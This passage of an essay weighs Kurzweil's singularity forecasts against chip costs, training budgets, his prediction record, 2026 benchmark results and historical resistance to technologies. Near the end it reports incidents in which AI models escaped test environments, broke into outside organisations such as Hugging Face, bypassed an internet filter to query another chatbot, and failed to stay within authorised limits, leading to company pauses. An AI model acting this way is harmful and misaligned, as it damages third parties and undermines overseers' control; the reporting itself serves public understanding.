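| Average AI chip, late 2025 | 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^14 | 29-fold |
| TPU v6e, at Google's cost | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | 22-fold |
| RTX 5090, at launch price | 32-bit | 5 × 10^13 | 190-fold |
| RTX 5090, at launch price | 8-bit | 4 × 10^14 | 24-fold |

These figures favor Kurzweil because they use peak speeds that real programs seldom reach and prices that cover only the chip or card, not the rest of the computer. The conversion between formats is approximate because some chips are better at one format than you would expect from their total.

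On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10^10 calculations per second in 2005 and should have bought about 10^17 by the end of 2025, which is 21 doublings. Measured in 8-bit operations on the average AI chip, the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled about 12 times, or once every 1.8 years.

The pace has varied. In early 2017, AI Impacts found that price-performance near the top of its range was doubling only every 3.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* put the doubling time at 2.1 years for chips used in machine learning. From 2023 to 2025, price-performance rose by about 49 percent a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years (range 1.4 to 2.3). It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That one-year rise was close to Kurzweil's yearly doubling, but the average over the three years was slower.

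If 49 percent annual growth continues, $1,000 will buy 10^16 8-bit operations per second around 2036 and 10^26 around 2094. Those dates are about 13 and 45 years later than on Kurzweil's curve. Epoch AI's range of growth rates puts the second date between 2079 and 2114.

Kurzweil's prediction about supercomputers was much more accurate. He expected the largest machines to reach 10^16 calculations per second by 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in November 2011. But a government can reach such a target by paying for a bigger machine, so reaching it is weak evidence about the price of computing.

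### Why the gains now come from specialised chips

*Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* lists processor clock speed among the exponential curves in Kurzweil's 2005 book and accuses him of cherry-picking his examples. That curve flattened almost as soon as the book came out. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 3.8 billion cycles per second in 2004, and twenty years later its successors reached only about 6 billion in short bursts.

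The reason is heat. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch), V the voltage and f the clock speed. When engineers halved a transistor's length and width, C and V both halved and f could double. Each transistor then used a quarter of the power on a quarter of the area, so the chip got no hotter. Around 2004 they could no longer lower the voltage much, because very small transistors leak current even when they are off. At a fixed voltage, the same shrink with a doubled clock speed leaves each transistor using as much power as before on a quarter of the area, so every square millimetre gets four times as hot.

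Chip designers responded by putting many processors side by side. This works well for AI, which consists mostly of huge numbers of multiplications that don't depend on one another, but it doesn't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

Moore's law, in the narrow sense of transistors per chip, has held up better than growth in clock speed. The counts Thorstad cites for 1972 and 2022 amount to 25 doublings in 50 years, or one every two years, though the 2022 chip was two pieces of silicon joined together. New factories also cost more with each generation, so the price of a transistor has fallen more slowly than its size.

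Most chips are still made of silicon rather than the carbon nanotubes Kurzweil expected, and the extra improvement has come mainly from specialisation. In one Intel processor core from the 2010s, arithmetic circuits took up 21 percent of the silicon and control circuits took up 30 percent. In a Google AI chip of about the same age, the shares were 39 percent and 2 percent. Designers also switched to shorter numbers, because neural networks tolerate rounding errors that would ruin a weather forecast.

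These sources of improvement are limited. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before reaching a single bit. The share of a chip used for arithmetic can't exceed 100%. Memory is also falling behind. Its speed and capacity double about every four years, while the speed of computation doubles every 2.3. Over a decade, computation becomes about 20 times as fast and memory only about 5 times, so chips spend more time waiting for data.

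This record gives some support to both sides. A new approach took over when clock speeds stalled, as Kurzweil predicted, and the twenty-year pause in improvement that Modis expected didn't happen. But the new approach didn't restore yearly doubling, and under Kurzweil's law the doubling time should have shortened.

### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

AI has improved much faster than chips have. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used to train leading language models grows about fivefold each year. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

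Kurzweil's law is about what a fixed sum buys, so it can explain only part of this growth. Training computation is roughly

C = B · P · R

where B is the budget, P is the price-performance of chips and R covers everything else, such as how fully the chips are used. Yearly growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add up and each factor's share of the total can be calculated.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

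| Source of growth | Growth a year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips (P) | 1.5-fold | 25% |
| Larger budgets (B) | 2.4-fold | 54% |
| Everything else (R) | 1.4-fold | 21% |
| Training computation (C) | 5-fold | 100% |

The three measured rates cover different periods, so the shares are rough. Cottier and Rahman's *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (2024) implies that budgets grew faster, by 2.8-fold a year, which would make the budget share 65 percent. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that by July 2026 the most expensive training run cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. That is closer to 2-fold a year, which would make the budget share 43 percent. On any of these figures, budgets contributed more than cheaper chips did.

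At fivefold growth a year, training computation increases about 15,600 times over six years. Cheaper chips alone would have increased it 11 times. Without the extra spending, AI companies in 2026 would be training models of a size they had passed by 2022.

Kurzweil expected spending on computation to grow, but slowly. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his book's argument, in which annual world spending rises from over $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030. That is growth of about 10 percent a year, while AI training budgets have grown by more than 100 percent a year.

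### How long the spending can continue

If training costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, a run that costs $400 million today would cost $1 trillion around 2035. By about 2040 it would cost as much as the world now produces in a year. Budgets must therefore stop growing this fast well before 2045. Once they do, only cheaper chips and better methods could continue the trend.

The slowdown may start sooner for the leading AI companies. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year. But the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, so the leaders have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply. If a company's computing power grew fivefold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, its share would double every year, rising from a tenth to the whole in a little over three years.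 According to Epoch AI, the leaders could then keep up their pace only if the whole industry expanded faster, which would take dramatic economic changes, with capital spending on AI already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Total production is also the best test of Kurzweil's forecast that by the early 2030s the world would add at least 10^26 calculations per second of computing capacity each year, as much as all human brains combined. Based on Epoch AI's sales figures, the AI chips sold in 2025 cost about $196 billion and can perform about 3 × 10^22 8-bit operations per second. If production grows 2.5-fold each year, it will reach 10^26 around 2034, only slightly later than he said.

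But cheaper chips would account for only a factor of 1.5 in that growth. Yearly spending on the chips would have to rise to about $19 trillion, a sixth of today's world output. If spending levelled off at the $1 trillion Kurzweil assumed, production would not reach 10^26 until about 2042.

Electricity is another constraint. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. If the largest site doubled in size every year, within nine years it would use as much electricity as the United States does now. More efficient chips would delay this, but they would prevent it only if their efficiency improved as fast as the companies expanded.

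### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

Kurzweil often cites his record as a reason to trust his dates. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", or 86 percent in total, with 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" means he expected the prediction to come true within a few years, which he thought close enough because the book gave its dates by decade. In 2017, however, he told Fortune that 78 percent had been correct "exactly to the year".

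Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, he split them into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online. Each received the statements in a different random order, so that people who gave up early wouldn't all have judged the same ones. Nine volunteers rated statements on a five-point scale from true to false, and a second group made a separate assessment. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019 and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results of that round.

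| Who judged | Predictions for | True or nearly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Much of the difference comes from how generously people read the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and counted this as true because people carried iPods in their pockets or wore small ones as pins. A volunteer who pictured a computer sewn into a jacket would have marked it false. Kurzweil also counted three-dimensional chips as "commonly used" because most image sensors contained stacked circuits, though he admitted that most other chips did not.

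The scores also depend on how the judge divides up the text. Kurzweil had earlier counted only 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 of them correct or essentially correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Armstrong's list counted a forecast of intelligent roads for long journeys separately from the remark that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The first was false and the second true, so they cancelled out, even though the first was a bold forecast and the second a safe guess. Many of the predictions were also right or wrong together. The 2019 list contained several on convincing virtual reality, and all of those failed.

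The volunteers could be biased too. Some may not have known about products that already existed, and people who volunteer to mark a famous futurist's work may enjoy finding mistakes. But both groups scored him far below his own figure, and I trust them more than a forecaster marking himself. *Assessing Kurzweil* still calls him an acceptable forecaster, since even 30 percent is much better than chance for predictions this specific. But nobody has measured how often such predictions would come true by chance, or asked other forecasters from 1999 to do the same exercise.

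One reader commented that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. He had expected "massively parallel neural nets" to be in wide use by 2019, for example, when few others did. Another suggested that everything he predicts may simply take twice as long as he says. That fits the price of computing, which has managed 12 of the 21 doublings on his curve, but it doesn't fit language models, which are far ahead of half speed. (Two of his predictions for 2019, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true a year late because of the pandemic.)

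A more personal objection is that forecasters tend to predict breakthroughs just in time to benefit from them. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT noticed that colleagues who expected people to upload their minds tended to predict this would happen at about the time they themselves turned 70. Kevin Kelly later called this the Maes–Garreau law. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and will be 97 in 2045, so the singularity he predicts for that year would come in time for him only if his predictions about ageing also come true.

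Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the law on 55 predictions of human-level AI. Only 12 (22 percent) fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life. This counts against the strict version of the law, in which people choose the last date they can hope to see, but less strongly against the looser suspicion that they prefer a date within their lifetime.

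Armstrong and Sotala found that about a third of experts placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. They also concluded that experts and amateurs made indistinguishable predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that conclusion to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. Kurzweil, at least, chose 2029 when it was thirty years away and has not moved the date since.

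### What AI systems can do in late 2026

Tests of AI systems are a more direct guide than the cost of computing to whether that date will hold. The next table gives results that METR, the ARC Prize Foundation and Epoch AI have published for four of the best-known tests.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 4 minutes (March 2024) | about 12 hours (February 2026) |
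| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (August 2025) | 167 (September 2026) |

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours takes seven or eight doublings, or about one every three months. But the tasks are mostly in software and have clear criteria for success, and a 50 percent success rate would be useless in many jobs. METR says its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the strongest models had reached that limit by May 2026.

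ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, all of which people can solve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software ARC Prize uses to compare models. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. ARC Prize doesn't claim that this makes Astra human-level AI, and a score that depends so heavily on the surrounding software is hard to attribute to the model alone.

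FrontierMath's hardest tier consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, so the two scores come from different versions. The change in versions cannot account for such large progress, but the test is now nearly useless for measuring further progress.

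The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests on one scale, which makes it harder for AI models to max out than a single test. It has risen by about 14 points a year since companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That steady rise shows no sign of acceleration over the past two years, but ability may still have accelerated, because nobody knows whether 14 points represents the same gain each year.

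The results make human-level AI by 2029 far more plausible than most of Kurzweil's critics thought in 2005. But his prediction covers all intellectual work, including long projects for which nobody has written down what counts as success, and these tests barely measure that kind of work.

### AI's share of AI research

The tests also can't tell us whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, which matters most for the years after 2029. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, summarises what the company published about its own work:

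- Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its products.
- On a test of speeding up the code that trains a model, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster on average, while a skilled person manages about fourfold.
- On one problem in AI safety, Claude agents closed 97 percent of the available performance gap, while two researchers closed 23 percent in about a week.

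In his lecture to the IMF, Clark said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work, and the estimate is based on ratings made by Claude models.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and becomes ten times faster, research overall becomes only 1.8 times faster. The safety experiment is more impressive because the agents did the research themselves, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. Anthropic says its models are still much worse at choosing their own goals, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

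Evidence from outside the company is less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In a September article, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

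Naam's reading could still be right despite Anthropic's rapid rise from 1 to 26 percent, because AI could take over the easiest quarter of a laboratory's work without improving at the hardest tasks. The steady Epoch index supports Naam so far, but this evidence is early, since models that Claude helped to design in August would reach the public only months later. Even a clear speed-up would become an explosion only if research got harder slowly enough, and Davidson and Houlden's estimates leave open whether it would.

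### Whether the Singularity has begun

Several AI executives said the singularity was near or had arrived without waiting for this evidence. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk announced on 22 July that it had arrived. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports Altman's remark, published three days after Musk's announcement, that "we're now, like, in the singularity". Clark made a similar claim in October. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had said in March that human-level AI had effectively arrived, but he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*.

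Altman had been more careful a year earlier in his essay "The Gentle Singularity", where he described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI rewriting its own code without human help. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubts that even now Altman believes AI has crossed the threshold, since Altman expects AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, objects that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity".

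Bostrom is less dismissive and sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He compares the singularity to the edge of a black hole, where a traveller notices nothing unusual when crossing. But he says current systems can't keep learning from experience, so working with one is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined the word. He also says that people can still switch the machines off, and that some companies have quietly rehired staff after boasting that AI had replaced them.

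James Barrat, who has written about the dangers of AI since before language models, agreed with Altman. He pointed to the July attack in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. The attack is good evidence that companies can lose control of their models for days at a time, but the models were working toward a high score on OpenAI's test, so it is weak evidence of a machine pursuing its own purposes.

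The world is still far from the Singularity as Kurzweil defines it. AI Impacts reconstructs his threshold as the point when the computing capacity produced each year is a billion times that of all human brains, or about 10^35 calculations per second. That is about three trillion times the capacity of the AI chips sold in 2025. Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, lists two other signs that he expects by 2045: progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow, and no clear line between biology and technology. The second has hardly begun to appear. AI Impacts objects that the factor of a billion is arbitrary, since Kurzweil never explains why a much smaller amount of computing wouldn't transform society first. A lower threshold could therefore be reasonable, but the date of 2045 would not apply to it.

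Clark has the strongest case because he says which definition he is using, namely Vinge's, in which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. He cites AI systems that design viruses from scratch and have supplied core insights for long-standing mathematical problems. In July, a model from his company, Anthropic, helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades. These systems exceed most people in some fields. But by Anthropic's own figures, people still lead about three-quarters of the work of building its next model, so greater-than-human intelligence isn't yet driving progress even there. Clark acknowledges that he both narrates AI's progress and is one of the people responsible for it.

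He also expects AI to reverse the long decline in research productivity across science. If he is right, economists should be able to measure the rise in many fields, as Bloom and colleagues measured the decline. A year of remarkable results in mathematics and programming covers too little time and too few fields to establish such a reversal.

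## Can resistance stop or slow a technology?

AI could also fall behind Kurzweil's dates because people decide to slow it down. Kurzweil thinks only a worldwide dictatorship could do that. History only partly supports him. Opponents have held back several technologies for decades, but most of those were easier to monitor than AI and far less profitable.

### Stones in a stream

Kurzweil once compared ethical debates to stones in a stream, which the water runs around. Alan dates the remark to January 2020 and leaves out the word "biological". In the fuller wording on the quotation site Quotewise, Kurzweil says the debates haven't held up any "biological technologies" for even one week, so he was talking about disputes like the one over embryo research, not regulation in general.

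Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity Is Near* that regulation has had "no measurable effect" on the trends he describes, despite extensive rules throughout. His main example is stem-cell research. In 2001 the US government restricted funding for work on cells from human embryos, and he says the controversy only sped up other routes to the same goal, such as turning skin cells directly into other types of cell. He adds that people use new technology to get around old rules, as they did with telephone calls over the Internet.

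In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil also says the Great Depression, the world wars and the Cold War had no visible impact on how much computing a dollar buys. In Thompson's interview, *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics* (2017), he says the Second World War "didn't affect these trends at all".

His chart is too coarse to establish this. By his own figures, price-performance doubled about every three years between 1910 and 1950. If the war had stopped all progress for six years, computers would have fallen behind by two doublings, or a factor of four. Machines built in the same decade differ by more than that. War is also a poor test of resistance, because nobody was trying to stop computing. Governments paid for Colossus and ENIAC, two of the first electronic computers, to break German codes and calculate the paths of shells.

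The evidence on stem cells is mixed. In *Stem Cell Research Still Embattled After All These Years*, Barglow and Schaefer (2017) largely blame political opposition for slowing the research in the United States. But in MIT Technology Review's *Cloning, Stem Cells, and Medicine's Future*, Thomas Okarma, who ran the stem-cell company Geron, called the funding limits short-sighted but did not claim they had stifled the field. Geron had private money, so the limits affected it less than they affected universities. In 2006 the Japanese researcher Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, the kind of workaround Kurzweil would have expected. But Yamanaka found the necessary genes by drawing on earlier work with embryonic stem cells, so this alternative depended on the kind of research that opponents wanted to stop.

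The claim about one week is wrong even for biology. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain gene-splicing experiments. Researchers waited about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in February 1975. Kurzweil praised the conference to Thompson as a good model for AI. Gene-splicing research grew enormously afterwards, so opponents of a technology can't take much comfort from the delay.

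Fight Aging!'s *Regulation, Government, "The Singularity is Near"* (2005), a post on a blog that supports extending human life, disputes the idea that research driven out of one country will move to another. It argues that this would happen only if the world had a constant amount of freedom and incentive to do research. One reader replied that there will always be a country without the restriction. Drug development suggests the blog is right, at least where companies need the same few large markets. Regulators in all of those markets ask for extensive trials, so a company can't avoid the cost of trials by moving its laboratory.

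Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objects in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005) that Kurzweil overlooks whether governments should regulate AI. In the chapter on his critics, Kurzweil asks only whether regulation will slow technology. Elsewhere in the book, he says AI "will reflect our values because it will be us", and recommends an open free market as the best way to ensure this. Hibbard asks which of us Kurzweil means, since the wealthy and powerful would get AI first. He adds that people also build and control nuclear weapons, yet nobody concludes that the market should handle them.

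Hibbard also noticed an exception in Kurzweil's own views. In October 2005, Kurzweil and Joy argued in *The New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Kurzweil would have had no reason to object if he believed that restrictions never slow anything. He could reply that this is the fine-grained relinquishment he has always supported, but that would concede that restrictions can delay at least some uses of a technology.

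The history of nuclear weapons supports Hibbard's argument. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s, and today nine do. Treaties and export controls didn't stop the technology, but they probably slowed its spread a great deal.

### Chalmers's exception

Chalmers's argument for superintelligence allows for resistance. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", which *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) defines as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters would include a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, disinclination if most people decided they didn't want machines above the human level, and active prevention by legal, financial or military means. *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”* describes defeaters only as global catastrophes, which leaves out the ones Chalmers considers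 most likely.

He thinks motivation is the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion, though he doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. If the first machine above the human level badly wanted to build better ones, an explosion might be inevitable. If other such machines already existed, they might keep it under control. Machines could also decline to build successors, because people had designed them that way or because they realised that a cleverer machine might not serve their interests.

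Chalmers discussed efforts to actively prevent AI with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. The consensus was that the US government wouldn't try to stop AI, because that would make another country more likely to build it first.

Chalmers assumes that no defeater occurs, so his argument can't show that resistance will fail. To show that, Kurzweil needs evidence from technologies that people have already tried to stop.

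### Six technologies that people resisted

| Technology | Main opponents | Their methods | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machines | English textile workers | Breaking machines | The machines spread |
| Nuclear power | Residents, environmental groups | Protests, referendums, stricter safety rules | Growth slowed, and a few countries stopped |
| Supersonic airliners | Residents, environmental groups | Lobbying over funding and noise | Service ended in 2003 |
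| Genetically modified crops | European shoppers, environmental groups | Boycotts, national bans | Most planting took place elsewhere |
| Human reproductive cloning | Scientists, religious groups, governments | Laws, professional norms | No confirmed case |
| Heritable gene editing | Scientists, governments | Laws, professional norms, prison | Three known children |

In Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, an ethicist complains that people who call AI unstoppable like to compare its critics to the weavers who fought mechanical looms. Between 1811 and 1816, English workers known as Luddites broke machines that threatened their wages. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 100,000 twenty years later.

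English farm workers who broke threshing machines in 1830 had more success. According to *Captain Swing* (1969), by the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the machines didn't return on the old scale. Farmers gained little from threshing machines while labour was cheap, but a mill owner without power looms could hardly compete.

Resistance has stopped or slowed nuclear power in some countries, where opponents could vote and reactors were hard to build in secret. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that safety oversight made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. France kept building reactors and still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them, but nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17 percent in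 the mid-1990s to about 9 percent. AI Impacts estimates that the resistance in some countries costs tens of billions of dollars and leads to thousands of deaths each year.

Many people objected to the noise of supersonic aircraft. In 1964 the US government flew jets over Oklahoma City for six months to test whether residents would get used to sonic booms, and about a quarter said they couldn't. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Britain and France flew Concorde from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 aircraft entered service with airlines. High fuel costs would have kept the number low anyway, but the ban removed many of the most profitable routes. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, so resistance may turn out to have delayed civil supersonic flight over land by about fifty years.

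Genetically modified crops best fit Kurzweil's comparison of technology to a stream that flows round obstacles. In 2005 he wrote that even Europe was beginning to approve them. The European Union had approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize found mostly in Spain. But farmers in the rest of the world plant about 200 million hectares of modified crops, and Europeans import modified soya to feed their animals. Golden rice, designed to prevent vitamin A deficiency, has not got round the obstacles as well. Scientists announced it in 2000, and a Philippine court halted its cultivation in 2024.

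Dolly the cloned sheep was born in 1996, but no one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. In 2018 Chinese researchers reported the first monkeys cloned by the same general method, with two healthy babies from 79 embryos transferred to 21 females. Human cloning is therefore probably possible, but it would be dangerous, and few people want it because most infertile couples have better options. Dozens of countries forbid it. The United States has no federal ban, yet there are no known human clones there, so weak demand and scientists' disapproval seem to matter at least as much as the law.

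Heritable gene editing is easier than cloning, and opponents have not prevented it completely. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 review of national policies found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none explicitly allowed it. Nobody has reported another birth, but in 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study the method. If a safe version could prevent common diseases, demand would be much stronger than it is for cloning.

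### What makes resistance work

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects more cases of this kind, in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to other people. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also from AI Impacts, lists modified crops and human genetic engineering only as plausible cases that the group has not investigated. A list of successes can show us how resistance succeeded, but not how often it does.

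Geoengineering means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments, partly on the grounds that nobody has shown the method to be safe, although it is difficult to show this without experiments. The taboo on geoengineering research depended on very few people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

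In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers ran the first one for COVID only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts attributes this to officials' incentives, since they get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something useful.

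Preventing people from using a technology can also prevent it from improving. The cost of a new technology usually falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. If that percentage is 20, the cost of the Nth unit is

c = c₁ · N^(−0.32)

where c₁ is the cost of the first. An industry that builds only an eighth as many plants misses three doublings and pays almost twice as much for each plant. High costs then give customers another reason not to buy. AI companies may depend less on this kind of learning because they can improve a model inside their own laboratories before anyone else uses it.

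AI Impacts has one large doubt about its own cases, which is whether anyone stood to gain the full value of the technology. Much of the benefit of nuclear power, for example, is cleaner air, which no company can charge for. The incentive to develop a technology depends on what its makers can earn from it, and AI companies can sell what they make.

The following comparison is rough, but the pattern is fairly clear.

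| Technology | Number of producers | Visibility | Military or commercial pull | Success of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machines | Many | High | Strong | None |
| Nuclear power | Few | High | Moderate | Large in some countries |
| Supersonic airliners | Very few | High | Weak | Large |
| Modified crops | Few seed companies, many farmers | Moderate | Strong | Regional |
| Human cloning | Few | Moderate | Weak | Complete so far |
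| Heritable gene editing | Few at present | Low until birth | Weak so far | Nearly complete |
| Leading AI models | Few | Mixed | Very strong | Small so far |

Strong demand doesn't always defeat restrictions. Many governments would have liked nuclear weapons, but only large, expensive plants can produce the enriched uranium or plutonium they require. AI has a similar bottleneck. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The United States has limited exports of such chips to China since 2022. Kurzweil thought nanotechnology had no such bottleneck. His *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004) describes it as the result of countless separate projects to make things smaller, which nobody could find and stop one by one.

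AI is harder to resist than nuclear power for two reasons. First, inspectors can recognise a reactor during construction, but AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine. Second, nuclear waste grows about in proportion to the number of reactors, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone. Rules that stopped nine projects out of ten would prevent most nuclear waste, but might do nothing to prevent that danger. They could still delay the advances Kurzweil predicts if the remaining project was slower than the other nine would have been.

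### Resistance to AI in 2025 and 2026

Kurzweil's book quotes Leon Fuerth, Al Gore's former national security adviser, warning that most Americans would not "simply sit still" while an elite uploaded itself into cyberspace. Most Americans now want limits on AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent wanted AI developed as fast as possible. In a Future of Life Institute survey that year, 64 percent said superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. The institute campaigns for that position, so the survey's wording deserves some caution.

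These polls don't measure how much people would give up for a slowdown. Support for an outright pause was much weaker in the six-country poll described earlier. Public opposition also does little to stop or slow a technology unless it affects how people vote or what officials allow.

Opposition to data centres has had more direct effects, because a data centre needs land, power and often a vote by local politicians. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks such disputes, counted $98 billion of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. But Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Developers can also go elsewhere, so opponents have to win in nearly every suitable place to stop a project. When the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre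 in August 2025, its developer pursued the project on county land without the city.

New laws have mostly made AI companies more open without slowing them. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither bans the training of more powerful models. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

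The AI companies themselves have made the clearest interruptions.

| Company | What it held back in 2026 | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement-learning training for new products | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Other training and tool use by its most capable models | From September, with no end date |
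| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | October release shelved |

The first two followed the July attack on Hugging Face and appear in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's wider pause began after an agent in training bypassed a filter and queried an outside chatbot. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

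Accidents prompted these pauses more than campaigners did. AI Impacts found something similar with nuclear power, whose opponents still cite the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The pauses also show how hard it is for one company to slow an industry. Google announced its new Gemini model on 30 September, a few days after news of OpenAI's wider pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that in February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

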